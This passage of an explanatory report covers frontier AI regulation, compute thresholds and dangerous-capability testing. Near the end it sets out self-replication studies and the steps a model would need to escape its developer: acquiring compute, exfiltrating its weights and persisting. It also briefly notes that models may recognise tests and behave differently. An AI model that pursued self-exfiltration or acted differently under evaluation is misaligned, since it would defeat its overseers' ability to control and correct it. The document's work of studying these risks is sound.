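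Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July text, borrows California's list of critical safety incidents but would count theft of model weights or loss of control even if nobody were hurt. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

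None of these proposals had become law by early December. SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to take effect in January. A federal statute could override all three laws, and SB 53 explicitly yields to one.

### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported all three state laws. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they were no longer enough. The company had favoured transparency while the risks were unclear, he wrote, because early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks the hacking abilities of recent models have now made the risks clear. He wants a system similar to the American one for aircraft, with a regulator that can keep a model off the market, or remove it, if it fails safety tests.

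The accompanying legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would apply to companies that develop models using more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded developers with little revenue so far, which the state laws do not treat as large developers. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may eventually need less compute.

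Covered companies would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to start bringing in independent evaluators. These evaluators would get access to each company's most capable models and unredacted reports, and would publish their own view of the risks. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

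Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a release, and offers several options. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased or lacked enough time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, and forbid it to act on its own judgement of the risk.

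Compute would thus serve as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Evaluation is the framework's weak point. If the agency cannot use its own judgement, an evaluator's mistake could let a dangerous model through, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The framework also does not clearly require an outside evaluation before each release, although Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests one.

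Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as this one, and only on the matters the regime covers. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, which would write the state laws into federal law and then pre-empt them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for specifying pre-emption in far more detail than the threshold definitions, measurement methods and assessors the system would need.

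### Federal action without a number

While Congress debated, the federal government began to intervene in the release of particular models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which companies may submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and the government has not published a compute threshold for determining which models are covered.

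On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the government cited a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and warned that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides then discussed a shared method for judging jailbreaks, and the models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An analysis in *Lawfare* in October called the result a de facto licensing system.

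These interventions took a model off the market, which none of the compute laws does automatically. They also avoided a basic weakness of compute thresholds, which are only a rough proxy for danger, because officials reacted to a flaw in a specific model. Companies, however, could not know in advance what would lead to a withdrawal. Anthropic could have calculated years ahead whether SB 53 would apply to a planned model, but no published standard specified how serious a jailbreak had to be. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to *The Information*.

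Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would require companies to give the federal government access to their frontier models, which it defines by capability rather than by a fixed compute threshold. The National Security Agency would test the models and share guidance, but companies would not need approval to release a model and would not have to fix problems the agency found.

### The rules compared

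| Rule | Compute line | Who must act | What crossing it leads to | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological-sequence models; 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters | Developers and cluster owners | Reports to the federal government | None stated in the order | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Developers | Shutdown ability; no release if the risk is unreasonable | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
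| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 FLOP | Exporters of unpublished weights | Export licence for most countries | Export-control penalties | Rescission announced May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation below it | Developers of general-purpose models | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
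| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Developers | Risk management | 30 million won | In force; grace period on fines |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California, plus a filing before operating | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
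| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Filing from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP | Developers with over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Tests in four risk areas, outside evaluation, possible block on deployment | Fines that scale with global revenue | Proposal only |
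| US Executive Order 14409 | None published | Companies that volunteer | Cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release | None; the framework is voluntary | In effect since June 2026 |

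## How well does training compute pick out the models that need oversight?

Training compute is a good way to find the few models at the frontier, but a poor way to find every model with a particular dangerous ability. Developers need less compute each year to produce the same ability, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models that would have alarmed the people who set it. The largest training runs also keep growing, so the same threshold covers a growing number of models that have become ordinary.

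### The case for compute as a first filter

A regulator that cannot examine hundreds of models closely needs an easy way to choose a few. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure now available for this. Developers can estimate it before a large training run starts, so they can put strong security in place before there are any weights to steal.

Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer that wants to avoid attention can make a model do badly on a test while keeping the underlying ability, but with a given set of algorithms, it cannot use less compute without getting a weaker model. Outsiders can check the figure, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares university groups and small start-ups without a separate exemption.

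These advantages depend on training compute being closely linked to what a model can do. Epoch AI's method of estimating undisclosed training compute from test scores gives indirect evidence that it is. On models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is usually accurate enough to tell 10^25 from 10^26 FLOP if the developers are about equally efficient, but some are much more efficient than others. DeepSeek-V2, from an unusually efficient Chinese company, took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24.

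Heim and Koessler accept that the link between compute and actual risk is weaker still, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for it. They defend it only as a first filter. Regulators in other fields already use such filters to decide what to assess more closely, without treating a crossed threshold as proof of harm. The American Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a thorough ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

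Even if compute measures risk badly, critics of compute thresholds still have to show that the thresholds miss too many dangerous models, or flag so many harmless ones that examining them wastes effort.

### Better algorithms

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithmic efficiency improves and developers get more capability from the same compute. Suppose that it takes 10^26 FLOP today to train a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it will reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). After that, a company could train such a model without reaching the threshold.

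The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also citing research from 2024, gives a range of two- to sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

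| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for an ability to go from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess in 2026) | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 7 months |

The evidence behind all these figures is thin. The simplest method is to pick a level of ability and see how much compute successive models needed to reach it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried this and found yearly improvements from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method "quite unreliable". Comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 244-million-fold.

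The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, published one of the highest estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The 60× figure gives some levels of ability more weight than others. The median across levels was 16×, according to Ho's summary.

Small developers may not benefit from all of this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If gains grow with scale in this way, much of the apparent yearly progress happens only because developers keep training larger models. Ho estimates that the results imply a 2.23-fold improvement a year at 10^23 FLOP, which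 would lengthen the 2.1 years in the example to 2.9. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, far below any legal threshold, and did not cover post-training.

This decay shortens the warning a regulator gets. The first model with the pathogen ability took 10^26 FLOP, so in the EU its developer had to report and test it. If other companies can match it with less than 10^25 FLOP two years later, governments have had two years to study the ability and prepare for its spread. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a similar point about using the largest developers' lead to build defences. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, governments would have one year, which is long enough to fix many software flaws but probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine. They would get no warning if the first model with the ability were already below the threshold,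 so thresholds give warning only while the most capable models are also among the largest.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. Soon afterwards, developers began to make much of their progress with reasoning models, which they train, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

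According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On some tests, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests.

The EU and California count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, which partly answers this objection. But a legal total counts every operation equally, and a developer may gain far more capability from an operation spent on reinforcement learning than from one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI judges that three small OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI built them for work such as mathematics and programming, where larger models had a clear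 advantage until recently.

Inference compute is harder to deal with because it can improve a model's performance after training. For example, a user can ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos expect cost to limit how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. That is plausible for a service with millions of customers, but a criminal group that needs one good answer can afford to pay a lot for it.

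Heim and Koessler reply that these techniques also work on large models, and that some work better on them. A small model with good post-training is therefore unlikely to overtake one trained with hundreds of times more compute. This is a strong reply if the threshold is meant to find the most capable models, because their ranking stays much the same. But the same techniques may also give smaller models the ability to help with a pathogen, so the reply is weak if the threshold is meant to find every model that can do so. To allow for this, Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin, with the threshold set about ten times lower than the abilities of current models would justify.

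Reasoning models have also made outside estimates of training compute less reliable. Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate it for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because those scores depend partly on the compute the models use while answering.

### Distillation and small specialised models

Distillation can save even more compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Part of the measured progress in algorithms may come from distillation, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model.

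A distilled model (the student) mostly reproduces abilities that a larger model (the teacher) already has. If the teacher was above the threshold, its developer should already have tested it for the dangerous abilities that the student acquires. But the student may lack the teacher's safeguards, and it may belong to a different company in a different country, so a regulator that has information about the teacher may have no power over the student.

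DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly this can happen. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, months after OpenAI introduced o1, and it came close to o1's performance. According to DeepSeek's technical reports, R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The usual formula puts its pre-training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The total would exceed 10^25 only if DeepSeek had spent twice as much compute on later training as on pre-training. Ho attributes the quick catch-up to rapid progress in algorithms and data, and possibly to heavy distillation. The European Commission can designate a model like R1 individually, but American state laws don't provide for this and would not cover it.

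Some specialised models need so little compute that no general threshold could cover them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new medicines. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known biochemical agents, and others were new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

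According to Heim and Koessler, biological tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. By July 2024, one model had probably passed the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. Researchers have little evidence about how compute relates to ability in biology, where data quality matters more, and a threshold low enough to be useful might cover many academic laboratories. A general-purpose threshold does little to address the dangers of biological tools, so governments need other rules for them.

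### Use and safeguards

The best-known critique of these thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised it for policymakers. Cohere sells language models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

The primer argues that even a perfect measure of capability would be a poor measure of risk. A language model that searches a historical archive can do much less damage than a similar one that summarises patients' records for a hospital. A weak model can be dangerous if it was trained on harmful data, and careful safety training can reduce the danger from a strong one. Cohere compared using a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without checking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or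 a bare wire. It also worried that thresholds would draw attention away from existing harms such as bias and disinformation, because few models had crossed the thresholds.

Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute. Rules against discrimination in hiring should cover any system used for hiring, and copyright and privacy rules should cover every general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act works largely this way, with separate duties for high-risk uses. Cohere's argument would be decisive against a law that used compute to regulate every kind of harm, but it is much weaker against one that uses compute only to choose which developers must look for catastrophic risks.

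The point about safeguards is harder to answer, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how easily a user can get round their restrictions, and a compute threshold treats them the same. The American government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 was about a jailbreak, which a count of operations could not have revealed. A compute threshold is therefore acceptable as a filter only if someone examines the safeguards of the models it selects. The EU requires developers to do this, while California lets large developers decide in their own frameworks how thorough the examination should be.

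Some of the 2024 criticism is now out of date. A year after Cohere complained that few models had reached the thresholds, dozens had passed 10^25 FLOP. Cohere also asked for clearer rules on counting compute, and the Commission's guidelines now provide them in the EU. Its evidence that small models beat large ones was weaker than it looked, because Cohere measured size by number of parameters. A model with few parameters can still use a lot of training compute if its developer trains it on enough text. But Cohere correctly predicted that increasingly capable models would stay below a fixed threshold, as R1 and the small reasoning models show.

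### How many models pass a fixed threshold

A compute threshold can also fail by covering too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds used in law. They use Epoch AI's database of notable models to project how each year's new models will be distributed by training compute, then count the models above each threshold in a range of scenarios.

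"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 45 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. The number added each year grows from 32 in 2026 to an average of 44 in 2027 and 2028. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the paper forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

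In its latest full count, from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might have exceeded it. This is consistent with the forecast of 45 by the end of that year, although the count could be as high as 55 if all the uncertain models are included. Epoch AI counts different versions built on the same large training run only once, much as the Commission does.

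For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 models if investment stalled to 80 if it boomed. The two forecasts are broadly compatible, but both rely on Epoch AI's database, so any gaps in it affect both.

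Many of the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI's list of them includes the video generators Sora and Veo 2, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. If a rule requires only notification and testing, covering such models wastes some staff time. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

A regulator also has fewer companies to deal with than models. Only 12 companies developed the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and 19 of those models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

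### Moving the threshold

It isn't clear whether regular updates should lower or raise the threshold. To keep covering models with the same abilities, a regulator would have to lower it as algorithms improve. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 after two years. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, so the regulator would soon have hundreds of small developers to supervise. To keep the workload manageable, it would have to raise the threshold instead, which would exempt models whose abilities had recently seemed worrying.

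Heim and Koessler would raise or lower the threshold depending on what regulators learn. If models just above the threshold turn out to be harmless, or society becomes better at coping with them, regulators should raise it. If attackers become more numerous or more capable, regulators may need to lower it. Heim and Koessler also criticise the AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for changing the threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 FLOP but don't make a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous.

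A relative threshold would rise automatically as the largest training run grew. For example, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning find that a rule like this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold keeps growing.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the relative threshold at 5 × 10^25. Of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only four are above that threshold, and two more, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, are exactly at it. Llama 3.1 405B and Heron, the example model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be covered.

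A relative threshold keeps the workload steady, but it lets unregulated models become more capable every year. If the threshold rises fivefold a year along with the largest training runs, and algorithms become three times as efficient, the best model just below the threshold gains as much each year as it would from a fifteenfold increase in compute alone. At Ho's tenfold rate of algorithmic progress, the gain is equivalent to a fiftyfold increase. A relative threshold suits dangers that nobody has seen before, which are most likely to appear first in the largest models. It works badly for a known danger, such as help with pathogens, because that danger does not shrink when someone else trains a larger model.

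If the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest training run, a single company training a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP would raise it tenfold, and most other developers would immediately be exempt. Companies also could not calculate the threshold if a rival kept the size of that run secret. A regulator that received confidential reports could solve both problems by publishing a new threshold once a year and limiting how far it may rise.

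Effective compute is meant to correct for algorithmic progress by multiplying a model's training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference model. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since that model, Heron's 3 × 10^25 FLOP count as 3 × 10^26. But nobody knows the multiplier. Ho's range for a single year's progress would put Heron's effective compute anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

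A model's effective compute also depends on which test is used to judge whether two models are equally good, and a developer might have to reveal how efficient its secret algorithms are. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. They think it is better suited to internal use by companies, which can use it to decide when a model in training needs another round of safety tests.

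### Adding criteria or regulating companies

Lawmakers can keep the compute threshold and combine it with other criteria. Cohere proposed considering models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated tests of capability, safety or risk. User numbers would identify the models whose failures would affect the most people, but these figures exist only after release.

How a law combines its criteria matters as much as which criteria it chooses. If a model must pass both a compute threshold and a capability test before any duties apply, the law covers fewer harmless models but still doesn't cover R1. If either is enough, the law can cover R1, but many more developers must test their models to find out whether it applies. The AI Act avoids some of this burden by making compute the automatic trigger and letting the Commission designate exceptional models below the threshold.

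In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. The rules would cover a company based on a characteristic of the whole company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Extra scrutiny of large American banks works the same way.

Regulating whole companies rather than individual models would remove most of the problems with counting training compute at a developer like OpenAI or Google. It would no longer matter whether a model was distilled, owed its abilities to reinforcement learning or fell just short of 10^25 FLOP. The rules could also cover models that a company uses only internally. They could cover its protection against theft too, which often depends on company-wide systems. There are a dozen or so developers near the frontier, so a regulator could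 get to know each of them well.

A spending threshold would go out of date too. Heim and Koessler cite a figure that the computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for the chips used in AI. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability costs about a quarter as much each year. An ability that takes a $1 billion training run today would then take a $100 million run in about 1.6 years. A small company with an unusually good method, or one that relies on distillation, could stay below the spending threshold while producing a model as dangerous as a larger rival's. Large companies with modest AI projects might come under rules they don't need.

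California, New York and Illinois already combine the two approaches by reserving their heavier duties for developers that pass both a compute test and a revenue test. Anthropic's proposal does the same, with a lower compute threshold and a spending test as an alternative to revenue. Because a developer has to meet both conditions, these rules miss dangerous models from developers that fail either one. A rule that covered developers above either a compute or a spending threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, but regulators would still need a power like the Commission's to designate a model such as R1 if its developer were below both.

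## How are capability thresholds defined, and can tests show that one has been crossed?

AI companies define their capability thresholds in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and they decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. Tests can show that a model has a certain skill but rarely that it lacks one, and a skill shown in a test may not make the model dangerous in practice. Companies have therefore sometimes added safeguards before anyone had shown that a model had crossed a threshold, because they could no longer rule it out.

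### The wording at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by the 2024 summit in Seoul, where a larger group of developers promised to set thresholds, and all three have since rewritten them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. The table paraphrases their main thresholds, using the September 2025 wording for Google DeepMind. OpenAI sets two levels of threshold, High and Critical.

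| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe; separately, the ability to replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or doing all the work without people | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
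| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws. Critical: doing this with unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: full automation, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | Speeding up AI progress substantially, or doing the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost |
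| What crossing requires | Named protections for weapons; security, monitoring and reporting projects for automated research | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A written argument that the risk is acceptable before general release, and tighter security |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

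The companies would disagree about whether some capabilities cross a threshold. If AI tripled the pace of a company's research, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI treats as Critical. A model that could break into well-defended computer systems would cross a threshold at OpenAI but none at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic has no such threshold. He understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a company has to deal with them anyway.

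Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what the company compares it with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's biological threshold, which measures help relative to the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the companies instead compared each model with whatever else was on the market, each release might add too little help to cross the threshold, even if the total help available to an attacker had become enormous.

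### From a threat to a decision

Suppose Heron's developer wants to know whether the model could help novices make a biological weapon. The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Here, a few people with some laboratory training want to make a known pathogen. The developer lists the steps they would have to complete and judges which would stop most people. Then it writes the threshold, using a word like "significantly" to describe the amount of help that would cross it.

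Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting people make a weapon. The developer instead uses proxies, such as exam questions about laboratory work or harmless experiments that the model has to troubleshoot. It may also run an uplift trial, which compares people who can use the model with people who have only the internet. Every proxy is incomplete; for example, someone who writes a good plan with Heron's help may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

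Testers next try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They remove its trained refusals, give it tools and let it try many times. If they do this badly, Heron will look safer than it is. The developer also needs a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, or an attacker may find a better way to use it.

Anthropic's first policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements to match the effort that attackers would make and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It explained that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. That is probably true, but the change also removed two figures that outsiders could have checked.

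At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, weigh the evidence and make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model fails a task in all 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, we can rule out only success rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. At a 14% success rate, a user who tried ten times would have an almost 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, which weakens the evidence further.

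Tests can also become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, so the results could not show the limits of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the model's mistakes, including poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task, and partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

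The usual reply to the problem of failed tests is that no single failure proves much, but many kinds of evidence together can show that a model probably lacks an ability. The verdict is then an argument from that evidence, and its quality depends on who makes it and who is allowed to check it.

### ASL-3 and the biological threshold in 2025

Anthropic had to make such a decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. Participants who used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%.

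Anthropic had ruled out that any of its earlier models had crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it. It activated the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for Opus 4. These include separate AI models that screen conversations for help with weapons, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without these protections.

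The trial produced two numbers, and Anthropic had to judge which was too close to "significant" help. Its policy at the time made that easier by requiring the company to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Once Anthropic could not make that case for Opus 4, it did not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

This was a sensible way to handle weak tests. If Opus 4 was harmless, the screening annoyed some biologists and cost Anthropic money, but the company could later relax it, whereas clearing a dangerous model might have done irreversible damage. The same approach would be much harder to sustain if the required response were to stop development, because the company would then have to give up a model after every inconclusive test.

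### GPT-6 Astra and the cyberattack threshold in 2026

OpenAI went from doubt to a definite verdict on Astra, a model still in development, in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal.

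OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that this was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company would give access to the most advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders.

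Testers can more easily show that a model has crossed a threshold in cybersecurity than in biology, because they can safely let it attack a copy of a real system. A working attack proves that the model can carry out that attack. Testers still have to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

The red lines campaign had listed this threshold, with its halt on development, as an early example. When a model reached it, the result was a partial pause, four weeks of extra protection and a broad release. That may have been a reasonable response. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of both companies, thinks their decisions about what to release and when seem good so far. However, the safety of the release depended on whether OpenAI's safeguards would hold, and the tests that put Astra above the threshold measured only what the model could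 do.

### Has AI crossed the self-replication line?

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two models to software that let them run commands on a computer, and told them to copy themselves. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end without any human help. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. By the usual formula, both models took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts them below the EU's compute threshold. The paper contrasted these results with those of OpenAI and Google, which had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own leading models.

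Four months later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*. The institute's researchers reasoned that, to spread across the internet against its developer's wishes, a model would have to obtain money and computers, copy its weights out of the developer's systems, install itself on new machines, and keep running there. They built 86 tasks in 20 groups to cover these steps and tested five models on them.

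The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions were counted. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of poorly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

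Both teams could be right, because they tested different things. Pan and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download, and gave the models access to those weights. A model could then copy itself by moving files and starting a program, which takes some skill but doesn't require stealing the weights. A model like Claude would first have to get its weights past its developer's security, then find someone else's computers to run on, and pay for them or break into them.

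The scoring also affects whether a model appears to have crossed a threshold. *RepliBench* counted a task as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of passing. A real escape would require several steps in a row. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 41% of the time. But a model that fails at one step might find a way round it that the testers had not thought of, or a person might help.

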